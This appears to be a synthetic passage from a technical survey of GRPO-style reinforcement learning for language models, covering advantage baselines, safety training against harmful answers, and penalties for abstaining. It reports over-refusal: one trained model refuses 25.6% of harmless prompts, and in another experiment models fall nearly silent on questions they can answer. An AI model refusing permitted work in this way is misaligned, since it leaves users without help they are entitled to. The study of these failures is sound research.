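The method in the last row matches GRPO without using its normalization, and Xiong and colleagues report that the normalization had little effect. A model trained only on correct answers did almost as well and learned faster at first, but its answers quickly became less varied, and GRPO eventually overtook it.

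This is in tension with Zhu and colleagues' finding in the last section that training only on wrong answers can work nearly as well as GRPO. However, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, found that training with Zhu and colleagues' best recipe, which gives -1 for a wrong answer and +0.1 for a correct one, could suddenly collapse. In their example, wrong answers surged and the number of fully solved problems fell sharply.

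Nan and colleagues nevertheless want to learn from all-wrong groups. Their method calculates the mean and standard deviation as if the group contained one more answer with the highest possible reward. If that reward is 0, the mean becomes -6.8, and our four answers have advantages of -0.90, -0.62, -0.34 and -0.06. All four are now negative, even though the model has not produced a harmless answer. Every advantage is also negative when the real rewards are all equal and below the maximum.

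With graded rewards, the imaginary answer doesn't guarantee this. If three of the answers were complete recipes at -10, the mean would be -7.4 and the hint would still have a positive advantage. The imaginary answer also changes the average update only a little. Each answer's own reward makes up one-fifth of the baseline instead of one-quarter, so the average update, before division by the standard deviation, is 4/5 of the plain REINFORCE update instead of 3/4, in the same direction.

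The method did slightly better than GRPO on maths. Its single-attempt success rate was 76.7% on one test, compared with 76.2% for GRPO, and 10.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 10.0%. With 256 attempts per problem on AIME, it solved 60.0% of the problems and GRPO solved 53.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30. Nan and colleagues also set a tighter limit on decreases in probability than on increases, because the extra negative advantages could make training unstable.

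### A threshold for failed answers

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, object to a group mean that rewards failures. They write b for the mean and R for the reward of a failed answer, and assume for simplicity that failures have negative rewards. A failure then gets a positive advantage whenever

$$b < R < 0$$

In our first group, b is -8.5, so the answers with rewards of -8 and -7 meet the condition. Garg and colleagues think a failed answer should never get a positive advantage, at least where correctness is objective and the rewards are a rough measure of it.

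Researchers at the chip company Cerebras studied this by training Qwen3-8B to check solutions to programming and maths problems. The model is given two candidate solutions and rates each one -2, -1, 1 or 2, where a higher number means more confidence that the solution is correct. Its reward depends on how far it rates the correct solution above the wrong one.

| Rating of the correct solution minus rating of the wrong one | Reward |
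|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| -2 to 0 | -1 |
| -4 or -3 | -2 |

In one example, the model rates the correct program -1 and the wrong one 1, and gets a reward of -1. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, this one and one other get -1 and the remaining six get -2. The mean is -1.75, so the mistaken rating has an advantage of +0.75 before normalization, and GRPO makes it more likely. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the attempts were failures with a positive advantage.

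The remedy is to replace the group mean with

$$b = \max(\text{threshold},\ \text{mean})$$

While the group's average reward is below the threshold, the threshold is the baseline, so every failure gets a negative advantage. Once the average rises above the threshold, the method works like GRPO, and even a good answer gets a negative advantage if it scores below the average. For the checking task, Garg and colleagues set the threshold at 0, between the rewards for right and wrong verdicts. The group average was the baseline for only about 30% of the samples early in training, but this share later rose to 80%.

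The method depends on how rewards compare with the threshold, and Garg and colleagues say that their argument doesn't need negative rewards. If we add 3 to every reward and to the threshold, the failures score 1 and 2, the threshold is 3, and the method behaves as before. If we add 3 to the rewards but leave the threshold at 0, every group mean is above it and the method becomes ordinary GRPO. The threshold is like the default in Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm, which also has to shift with the values of the outcomes.

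Garg and colleagues give a second reason for the threshold. The mean of a few answers is sometimes below the policy's true expected reward, which makes every advantage in the group too high. They estimated the expected reward for 80 problems from 128 attempts each and compared it with the means of random groups of eight. GRPO's baseline was too low about half the time. The threshold eliminated this error on medium and hard problems, but on hard ones it did so by making every baseline too high. The threshold is therefore useful there only if overestimating advantages does more damage than underestimating them, which they argue it does.

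The results are mixed. The table shows the average accuracy over 16 attempts at each problem.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | With the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Programming | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Programming | Maths | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Maths | Programming | 47.0 | 47.2 |

The threshold lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points on the kind of problem the model had trained on. It raised accuracy on maths by 1.5 points after training on programming, but raised accuracy on programming by only 0.2 points after training on maths. Garg and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation, which is plausible for the gain on maths but hard to support with the gain on programming.

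After training on programming, the differences were largest on problems of medium difficulty. The threshold lowered accuracy on medium programming problems from 93.1% to 88.8% and raised it on medium maths problems from 78.2% to 82.3%. Accuracy on hard maths problems was almost the same, at 35.7% with GRPO and 35.9% with the threshold. None of these experiments involved harmful answers, so they did not test the threshold's effect on harm.

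### What the threshold changes on average

When every answer the model can give scores below the threshold, the baseline is constant, and a constant baseline doesn't change the average update if the model trains on its own fresh answers. So if we set the threshold at 0 for the poisoning answers, the vague hint should still gain probability on average, even though its advantage is always negative.

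A threshold of 0 is the same as having no baseline here, as in the example with three answers in the last section. Suppose the four answers are equally likely, the learning rate is 1, and we don't divide by the standard deviation. Then the hint's logit rises by 0.375 on average, the same as with a baseline of -8.5. The threshold prevents the update from rewarding the hint directly, but the penalties on the worse answers push probability towards it.

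When some groups average above the threshold and others below, the baseline depends slightly on each answer's own reward, so the average update changes. But raising an answer's reward by 1 raises the baseline by at most 1/G, so a better answer still gets a more positive average update than a worse one. The least harmful answer still becomes more likely, even when all of the policy's answers are harmful.

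This reasoning fails if developers combine the threshold with DAPO's practice of discarding groups in which every answer gets the same reward. Discarding these groups makes no difference when the baseline is the group mean, because their advantages are zero anyway, but with a threshold they would have pushed the model away from its most common failures. Suppose a model gives an answer with a reward of -8 nine times out of ten and one with a reward of -7 otherwise, and we sample groups of two.

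| Baseline | Groups with equal rewards | Average change in the logit of the -8 answer, per group |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | kept or discarded | -0.09 |
| Threshold of 0 | kept | -0.18 |
| Threshold of 0 | discarded | +0.99 |

In the last row, training favours the more harmful answer. The less harmful one makes up 10% of the model's answers but half of those in the mixed groups, which are the only groups left. Since the threshold penalises both answers, the less harmful one gets far more than its share of the penalties. The same problem arises when training on an older policy's answers, where the samples no longer match the model's own probabilities. In the checking task, discarding the unmixed groups could make very wrong ratings more likely and mildly wrong ones less likely. Discarding them doesn't affect the choice between an answer below the threshold and one above it, because their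 advantages have opposite signs.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort the average. If we sample groups of two from the four equally likely poisoning answers, keep the threshold at 0 and divide by each group's standard deviation, the complete recipe gains very slightly on average. Its reward is at the end of the list, so its groups tend to have a larger standard deviation, and dividing by it shrinks the recipe's penalty. The answer at -9 loses the most. A developer who wants a threshold to preserve the order of harm should keep the equal groups and leave out the division.

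A threshold above all the rewards can keep the model from settling on a bad answer after an unlucky early sample, even when it doesn't change the average update. A high baseline had this effect in Chung and colleagues' bandit experiments.

The threshold also affects when the logit of an unsampled answer rises. Suppose the model would refuse 1% of the time, and a refusal has a reward of 0. With a threshold of 0, sampling a poisoning answer with the average reward of -8.5 raises the refusal's logit by 8.5 × 1% = 0.085, even if the group contains no refusal. With the group mean, the advantages add up to zero, so groups without a refusal don't change its logit, which rises only when the model samples a refusal. The average gain per sampled answer is almost the same either way, but the threshold of 0 spreads it over many small updates.

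This helps little when the refusal is very rare. If its probability is one in a million, each poisoning answer raises its logit by only 0.0000085. Nearly all the probability taken from one harmful answer goes to other harmful answers.

### When the model never samples a harmless answer

The best argument for relative training is that a harmful answer's positive advantage may be temporary, because the model can improve in steps. A vague hint is less harmful than a recipe, and a model that learns to give hints may next produce a vaguer hint, then a warning and finally a refusal. Each becomes the best answer in its group and lowers the advantage of the worse ones, as the refusal did to the -8 answer in the first table. Since all the answers come from one network, an update that makes hints more likely may also make the model more cautious in general.

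GRPO also strongly reinforces a rare success. If one answer in a group of eight is harmless and the other seven are equally harmful, the harmless one gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and the others get about -0.38 each. On this view, the problem that a threshold solves goes away once the model samples a better answer.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) observes that GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that a model consistently generates. It contrasts this with an earlier experiment that sampled 160 answers to different prompts and trained on the ten best and ten worst. In that experiment, even an unlikely harmful strategy could enter the training data if it scored well. GRPO compares only a few answers to the same prompt, which helps a safe model stay safe but also keeps a harmful model that almost never refuses from learning to do so.

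The small improvements in such a model can also stop before the model learns to refuse. If the hint is the mildest answer it ever samples, GRPO concentrates probability on the hint and does not directly make the refusal more likely. In a policy with a separate logit for each answer, the refusal becomes slightly less likely as the hint becomes more likely. A real network might generalise from hints to refusals, but the advantages don't ensure that it will.

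Developers could encourage new answers by rewarding each one for differing from the rest of its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO largely cancels such a bonus. Subtracting the group mean preserves the direction of the average update only if each answer's reward doesn't depend on the other answers. When two answers differ, both get the bonus, which raises the mean that GRPO subtracts. A bonus based on pairs of answers keeps none of its proper weight in groups of two, a third in groups of four and three-sevenths in groups of eight.

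They propose crediting each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward. In one experiment, a model had to reproduce the range of opinions in a survey, with two samples per question. GRPO raised the model's error from 0.20 to 0.49 by making it converge on the majority's answer, while the new method lowered the error to 0.08. But more varied answers alone wouldn't make a harmful model safe, since Chen and colleagues found that unsafe answers became more varied without becoming much rarer.

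Chen and colleagues instead add a term to the objective that raises the probability of an existing safe response to each harmful prompt, including the reasoning before the answer. This term doesn't depend on what the model samples, so it still provides a training signal when every sampled answer is unsafe. The safe responses come from *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains reasoning models on their own safe answers.

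Both studies measure how often the final model gives harmful answers, which relative advantages can't show. The table gives Chen and colleagues' percentages for Qwen3-8B. The first three columns show how often the model gave harmful answers to three sets of harmful prompts, and the last shows how often it refused harmless prompts.

| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused |
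|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.05 | 4.47 | 38.35 | 0.40 |
| GRPO | 27.74 | 2.24 | 30.10 | 2.00 |
| NGRPO (imaginary best answer) | 27.08 | 2.56 | 32.30 | 2.40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO | 23.24 | 1.89 | 23.24 | 1.60 |
| ThinkSafe | 9.14 | 0.32 | 7.35 | 1.20 |
| Chen and colleagues' full method | 3.99 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

GRPO's relative training reduced harm on all three sets, but more than a quarter of the answers to HarmBench prompts were still harmful. NGRPO, which makes the advantages in failed groups negative, brought no clear improvement, as would be expected if its average update points in nearly the same direction as GRPO's. The two methods with the lowest rates of harmful answers both train directly on safe answers.

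GRPO was less reliable on other models. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the share of harmful answers to StrongREJECT prompts rose from 8.31% to 31.95%. On a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, GRPO cut harmful answers sharply, but the model then refused 25.60% of harmless prompts, up from 0.40%.

The written safe answers account for only part of the full method's improvement over GRPO. The method also discards the answers with the least informative advantages, scores answers to harmless prompts partly for usefulness, and penalises the model for changing its behaviour on those prompts. With these other parts but without the safe answers, Qwen3-8B's average error was 4.68%, compared with 15.52% under GRPO. Adding the safe answers lowered it to 1.88%.

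One average in the comparison of components also can't be right if it was calculated the same way as in the main results. One version is listed with an average error of 2.36% over four tests, but in one of those tests it refused 14.40% of harmless prompts, which alone would make the average at least 3.6%. The full method's low harm rate has better support, since GPT-6 and human judges checked the same model and put its average error at 2.10% and 1.94%, respectively.

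## Penalising wrong answers when a model may abstain

To encourage a language model to abstain by saying "I don't know" instead of guessing, a scoring rule can give 1 point for a correct answer, deduct λ points for a wrong one, and give 0 for abstaining. A negative expected score for answering then means that answering is worse than abstaining. Someone who maximises the expected score will abstain at the right times, but a model trained on the same scores may not. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which can remove the effect of the penalty's size, and even without that division a model can stop answering questions it could answer correctly.

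### When to answer

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such hallucinations persist partly because most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

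They propose deducting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. Some exams have done this for years, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. If the model has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)\,q - \lambda$$

This is above 0, the score for abstaining, when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

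With a penalty of λ = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With λ = 4.5, the threshold is 4.5/5.5, or about 81.8%. A designer who wants a threshold of t can set the penalty to t/(1 - t), which is 9 for a threshold of 90%. For 75%, Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.

Suppose the model is 70% sure of a date. If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ = 4.5, answering has an expected score of 0.7 - 0.3 × 4.5 = -0.65, so the model should abstain. With λ = 1, the expected score is +0.4, so it should answer. The date is just as likely to be wrong in both cases, and only the penalty differs. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect the harm an error would do, but that this harm varies too much between uses for that to be practical.

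Adding a constant to all three scores leaves the threshold alone, while adding it only to the scores for answering moves it.

| Change | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answer if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | -4.5 | 0 | 0.818 |
| Add 4.5 to all three | 5.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.818 |
| Add 1 to answers only | 2 | -3.5 | 0 | 0.636 |
| Add 4.5 to answers only | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 0.5 from answers only | 0.5 | -5 | 0 | 0.909 |

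No score in the second row is negative, but the model should still abstain on the date, because answering has an expected score of 3.85 and abstaining scores 4.5. Dividing that row by 5.5 gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.818 for abstaining. Partial credit for "I don't know" is therefore the same rule as a penalty for errors, as Kalai and colleagues note. In the last three rows, abstaining stays at 0 while the other scores change, just as the end of an episode in reinforcement learning keeps a value of 0 when the rewards change.

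A negative average on a test with this kind of scoring is informative for the same reason. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, mention a leaderboard that gives 1 for a correct answer, -1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would have done at least as well as the rest.

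### Moving the score for abstaining

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with GRPO using these three scores, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. They also trained versions that changed only the score for abstaining. If abstaining earns *a*, the threshold becomes (1 + *a*)/2, so raising *a* should make the model more cautious.

The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B did on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when given retrieved documents. The percentages of correct answers in the second and last rows follow from the other figures.

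| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| -0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| -1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

When abstaining scored the same as a wrong answer, the model almost stopped abstaining, because a guess could not score lower than an abstention. Each increase in the score for abstaining led to more abstentions and fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones.

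Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best score for abstaining, because it gives the largest gap between correct and wrong answers (37.2 points, compared with 34.7 for a score of +0.5). But this measure counts an abstention as 0. If each abstention counted as half a point, the version trained with +0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 to 49.2. The experiment shows the effect of changing the score, but someone still has to decide how much an honest "I don't know" is worth.

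### How normalization loses the size of the penalty

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose the model rarely answers a question, so that a group of G samples contains one answer, with a score of r, and G - 1 abstentions, each with a score of 0. The mean is r/G, and the standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{r^2}{G} - \frac{r^2}{G^2}} = \frac{|r|\sqrt{G-1}}{G}$$

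The answer's advantage is therefore

$$\frac{r - r/G}{s} = \frac{r\,(G-1)/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \operatorname{sign}(r)\,\sqrt{G-1}$$

The size of r has cancelled, and only its sign is left. In a group of eight, a correct answer gets an advantage of √7, or 2.65, and a wrong one gets -2.65, whether the penalty is 1, 4.5 or 100. Since the answer is right with probability q, its average advantage is

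$$q\sqrt{G-1} - (1-q)\sqrt{G-1} = (2q-1)\sqrt{G-1}$$

This is positive whenever q is above 1/2. Che and colleagues conclude that in this situation GRPO replaces the designer's threshold with 1/2. The table compares the average advantages in a group of eight when λ = 4.5.

| Chance of being right | Expected score | Average advantage, mean subtracted only | Average advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
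| 0.3 | -2.85 | -2.49 | -1.06 |
| 0.7 | -0.65 | -0.57 | +1.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.39 | +2.12 |

In the middle row, the scoring rule favours abstaining, but GRPO makes the model more likely to answer. The same happens for every question with a chance of success between 0.5 and 0.818, even though the designer added the large penalty to discourage these guesses.

The problem is that GRPO uses a different unit for each group. It divides by a number 4.5 times larger when the answer is wrong than when it is right, so an error counts no more than a success. Economists had a similar problem when they shrank Ann's health values but not Ben's before averaging them. The choice of zero isn't responsible, because adding 10 to all three scores leaves every advantage the same. The sign in the formula then shows whether the answer scored above or below an abstention.

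The penalty starts to matter again when groups contain more answers, because correct and wrong answers then appear together and are measured in the same unit. For questions between the two thresholds, Che and colleagues show that GRPO encourages answering when it is rare and discourages it when it is common. The answering rate at which these effects balance falls as groups get larger. In groups of eight, a model with a 70% chance of being right would settle at answering roughly 70% of the time if it could adjust its rate for that question separately, even though it should never answer under the scoring rule.

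In *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, Gupta (2026) finds the same loss in a model with two actions. One action always gives a reward of 0.9. The other gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and all samples in a group that choose it get the same result, as can happen when software stores and reuses a tool's output. The second action's reward is 0.1 higher than the first's four times out of five and 0.9 lower the rest of the time, so its average reward is lower.

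Normalization preserves which action wins more often but discards the size of the wins. In groups of 64, with both actions equally likely, the average update therefore favours the worse action. If the group's mean is subtracted without dividing by the standard deviation, the average update favours the better action. These results come from an exact calculation, and Gupta did not train a language model.

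### A model that falls silent

Che and colleagues also trained real models with the three scores, using a penalty that puts the threshold at 0.818. They didn't divide by the standard deviation, and their baseline for each sample was the mean reward of the other samples in its group, which leaves the average update unchanged. The lost penalty therefore didn't cause any problems that arose in these runs.

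The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. The model had a success rate of 15% to 35% on each of 80% of the questions, and at least 90% on each of the rest. Its first word had to be one of two options, one to answer and one to refuse, so the researchers could read off the exact probability of answering. A refusal ended the response.

The researchers measured the effect on 500 other questions that the model answered well. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model had kept its knowledge, since it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer.

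The hard questions caused this. Answering a hard question, with a 25% chance of success, has an expected score of -3.1, while answering an easy one, with a 95% chance, has an expected score of +0.7. When 80% of the questions are hard and 20% are easy, answering everything scores about -2.4 on average, and refusing everything scores 0. The best policy would answer only the easy questions and score about +0.15. But the same network parameters control the decision to answer every question, so updates that discourage answering hard questions also discourage answering easy ones.

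In a comparison run, Che and colleagues set the reward advantages to zero for the hard questions and left everything else the same. The median probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000 throughout, which supports this explanation. They also prove that a model with a separate adjustable number for each question wouldn't collapse in this way.

Once the model is nearly silent, it has little opportunity to recover. If p is its probability of answering a question and v is the corresponding logit, the expected score changes with v at the rate

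$$p(1-p)\,\big[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda\big]$$

The factor p(1 - p) is 0.25 when p is one half, but about 0.00002 when p is 0.00002. At the smaller value, the expression still has the right sign for an easy question, but it favours answering only very weakly. Nearly every group consists entirely of refusals and so produces no update from the reward. Discarding these groups and sampling again, as DAPO does, doesn't increase the average push towards answering per sample.

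The penalty for leaving the original model does not reliably prevent this, even though the original model answered most questions. Its pull on v is p(1 - p) times the distance from the original logit, so it fades along with the reward's push. The total penalty is also limited. If the original model answered 88% of the time, the penalty for complete silence would be log(1/0.12), or 2.1, which a typical weight of 0.01 would reduce to 0.02 points. At the end of the three collapsed runs, the update from the reward was zero and the pull towards the original model was almost zero.

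The average reward can hide the collapse because it rises from well below zero towards zero as the model abstains more often, which looks like successful learning. The average would also rise without negative numbers. With the equivalent scores of 1, 0 and 0.818, it would go from about 0.39 to 0.818 in the example. Developers can detect the problem by tracking how often the model answers, especially on questions they know it can get right.

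A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually recovered in a single run. When allowed to refuse, it initially answered only about half of the questions it could get right. Its median probability of answering these questions fell to almost zero by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. The median returned to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the mean probability was only 0.65, so the model still refused many of the questions. Che and colleagues' theory predicts that recovery is possible but can take extremely long, and the smaller model did not recover in the same number of steps. With only one run, it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to size.

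### Reporting confidence instead of refusing

Che and colleagues propose that the model should answer every question during training and also report its confidence, c. A developer can then hide answers whose confidence is below 0.818 when people use the model. The reward is

$$\alpha\,y + 1 - (y-c)^2$$

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight on being correct. The squared term gives the highest expected reward when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right.

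That term isn't enough on its own. If a model is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3, its expected reward without α is 0.79. It could get 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting 0. With α = 2, the value the researchers used, the first policy gets 1.39 and the second still gets 1. Adding a constant to this reward can't change which policy is better, because every response contains an answer, so there are no refusals whose reward would stay at zero.

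In three runs with the smaller Qwen model, the share of questions the model was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to 78–81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run with the larger model, these figures reached 98% and 94%. The researchers used a small added component to read confidence from the network's internal state, so they haven't shown that a model would learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

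The experiments cover only short factual questions and two sizes of one model family. Che and colleagues chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, a condition their theory requires for a collapse. They did not test refusals written in the model's own words. The models they tested use the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer, and their full mathematical results don't cover such networks.

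### Training that reduced errors without silence

TruthRL seems to contradict these results, since it more than halved Llama's wrong answers on CRAG while the model still answered three-quarters of the questions. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also trained models successfully with scores of 1, -1 and 0. After normalization, it adds 1 - 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among the samples in the same group that attempted one.

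Suppose a group of eight responses has one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions. GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of 0.38. Since p̂ is 0.25, the adjustment raises this by 0.5, to 0.88. Because the adjustment is made after normalization, it doesn't change the advantages of the correct and wrong answers. When Pan and colleagues instead changed the reward for abstaining before normalization, accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the ordinary three scores.

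The adjustment leaves the threshold at 0.5, although they present it as an improvement on a fixed threshold. Like the ordinary scores, it favours abstaining when p̂ is below 0.5 and answering when p̂ is above it, only more strongly. It gave better abstention scores than the ordinary rule on 17 of 31 sets of questions, a small advantage that comes from a single run of 20 training steps.

Che and colleagues give two main reasons why neither method ran into their problems. First, both methods use a penalty of 1, so the designer's threshold is already 1/2 and GRPO has no larger penalty to erase. Second, the collapse into silence requires that answering every question loses points on average, which with a penalty of 1 happens only if the model gets fewer than half right. Selected questions or retrieved documents may keep its accuracy above that level.

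The second reason is less convincing for some of Wei and colleagues' results. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B originally got 30.6% of the CRAG test questions right and 48.1% wrong, so its answers lost points on average. After training with the three scores, it got 24.9% right and 8.7% wrong. It still answered a third of the questions, even though the condition for a collapse probably held if the training questions were about as hard as the test questions. This may be because the model wrote its refusals freely instead of choosing between two first words, a case that Che and colleagues have not tested.
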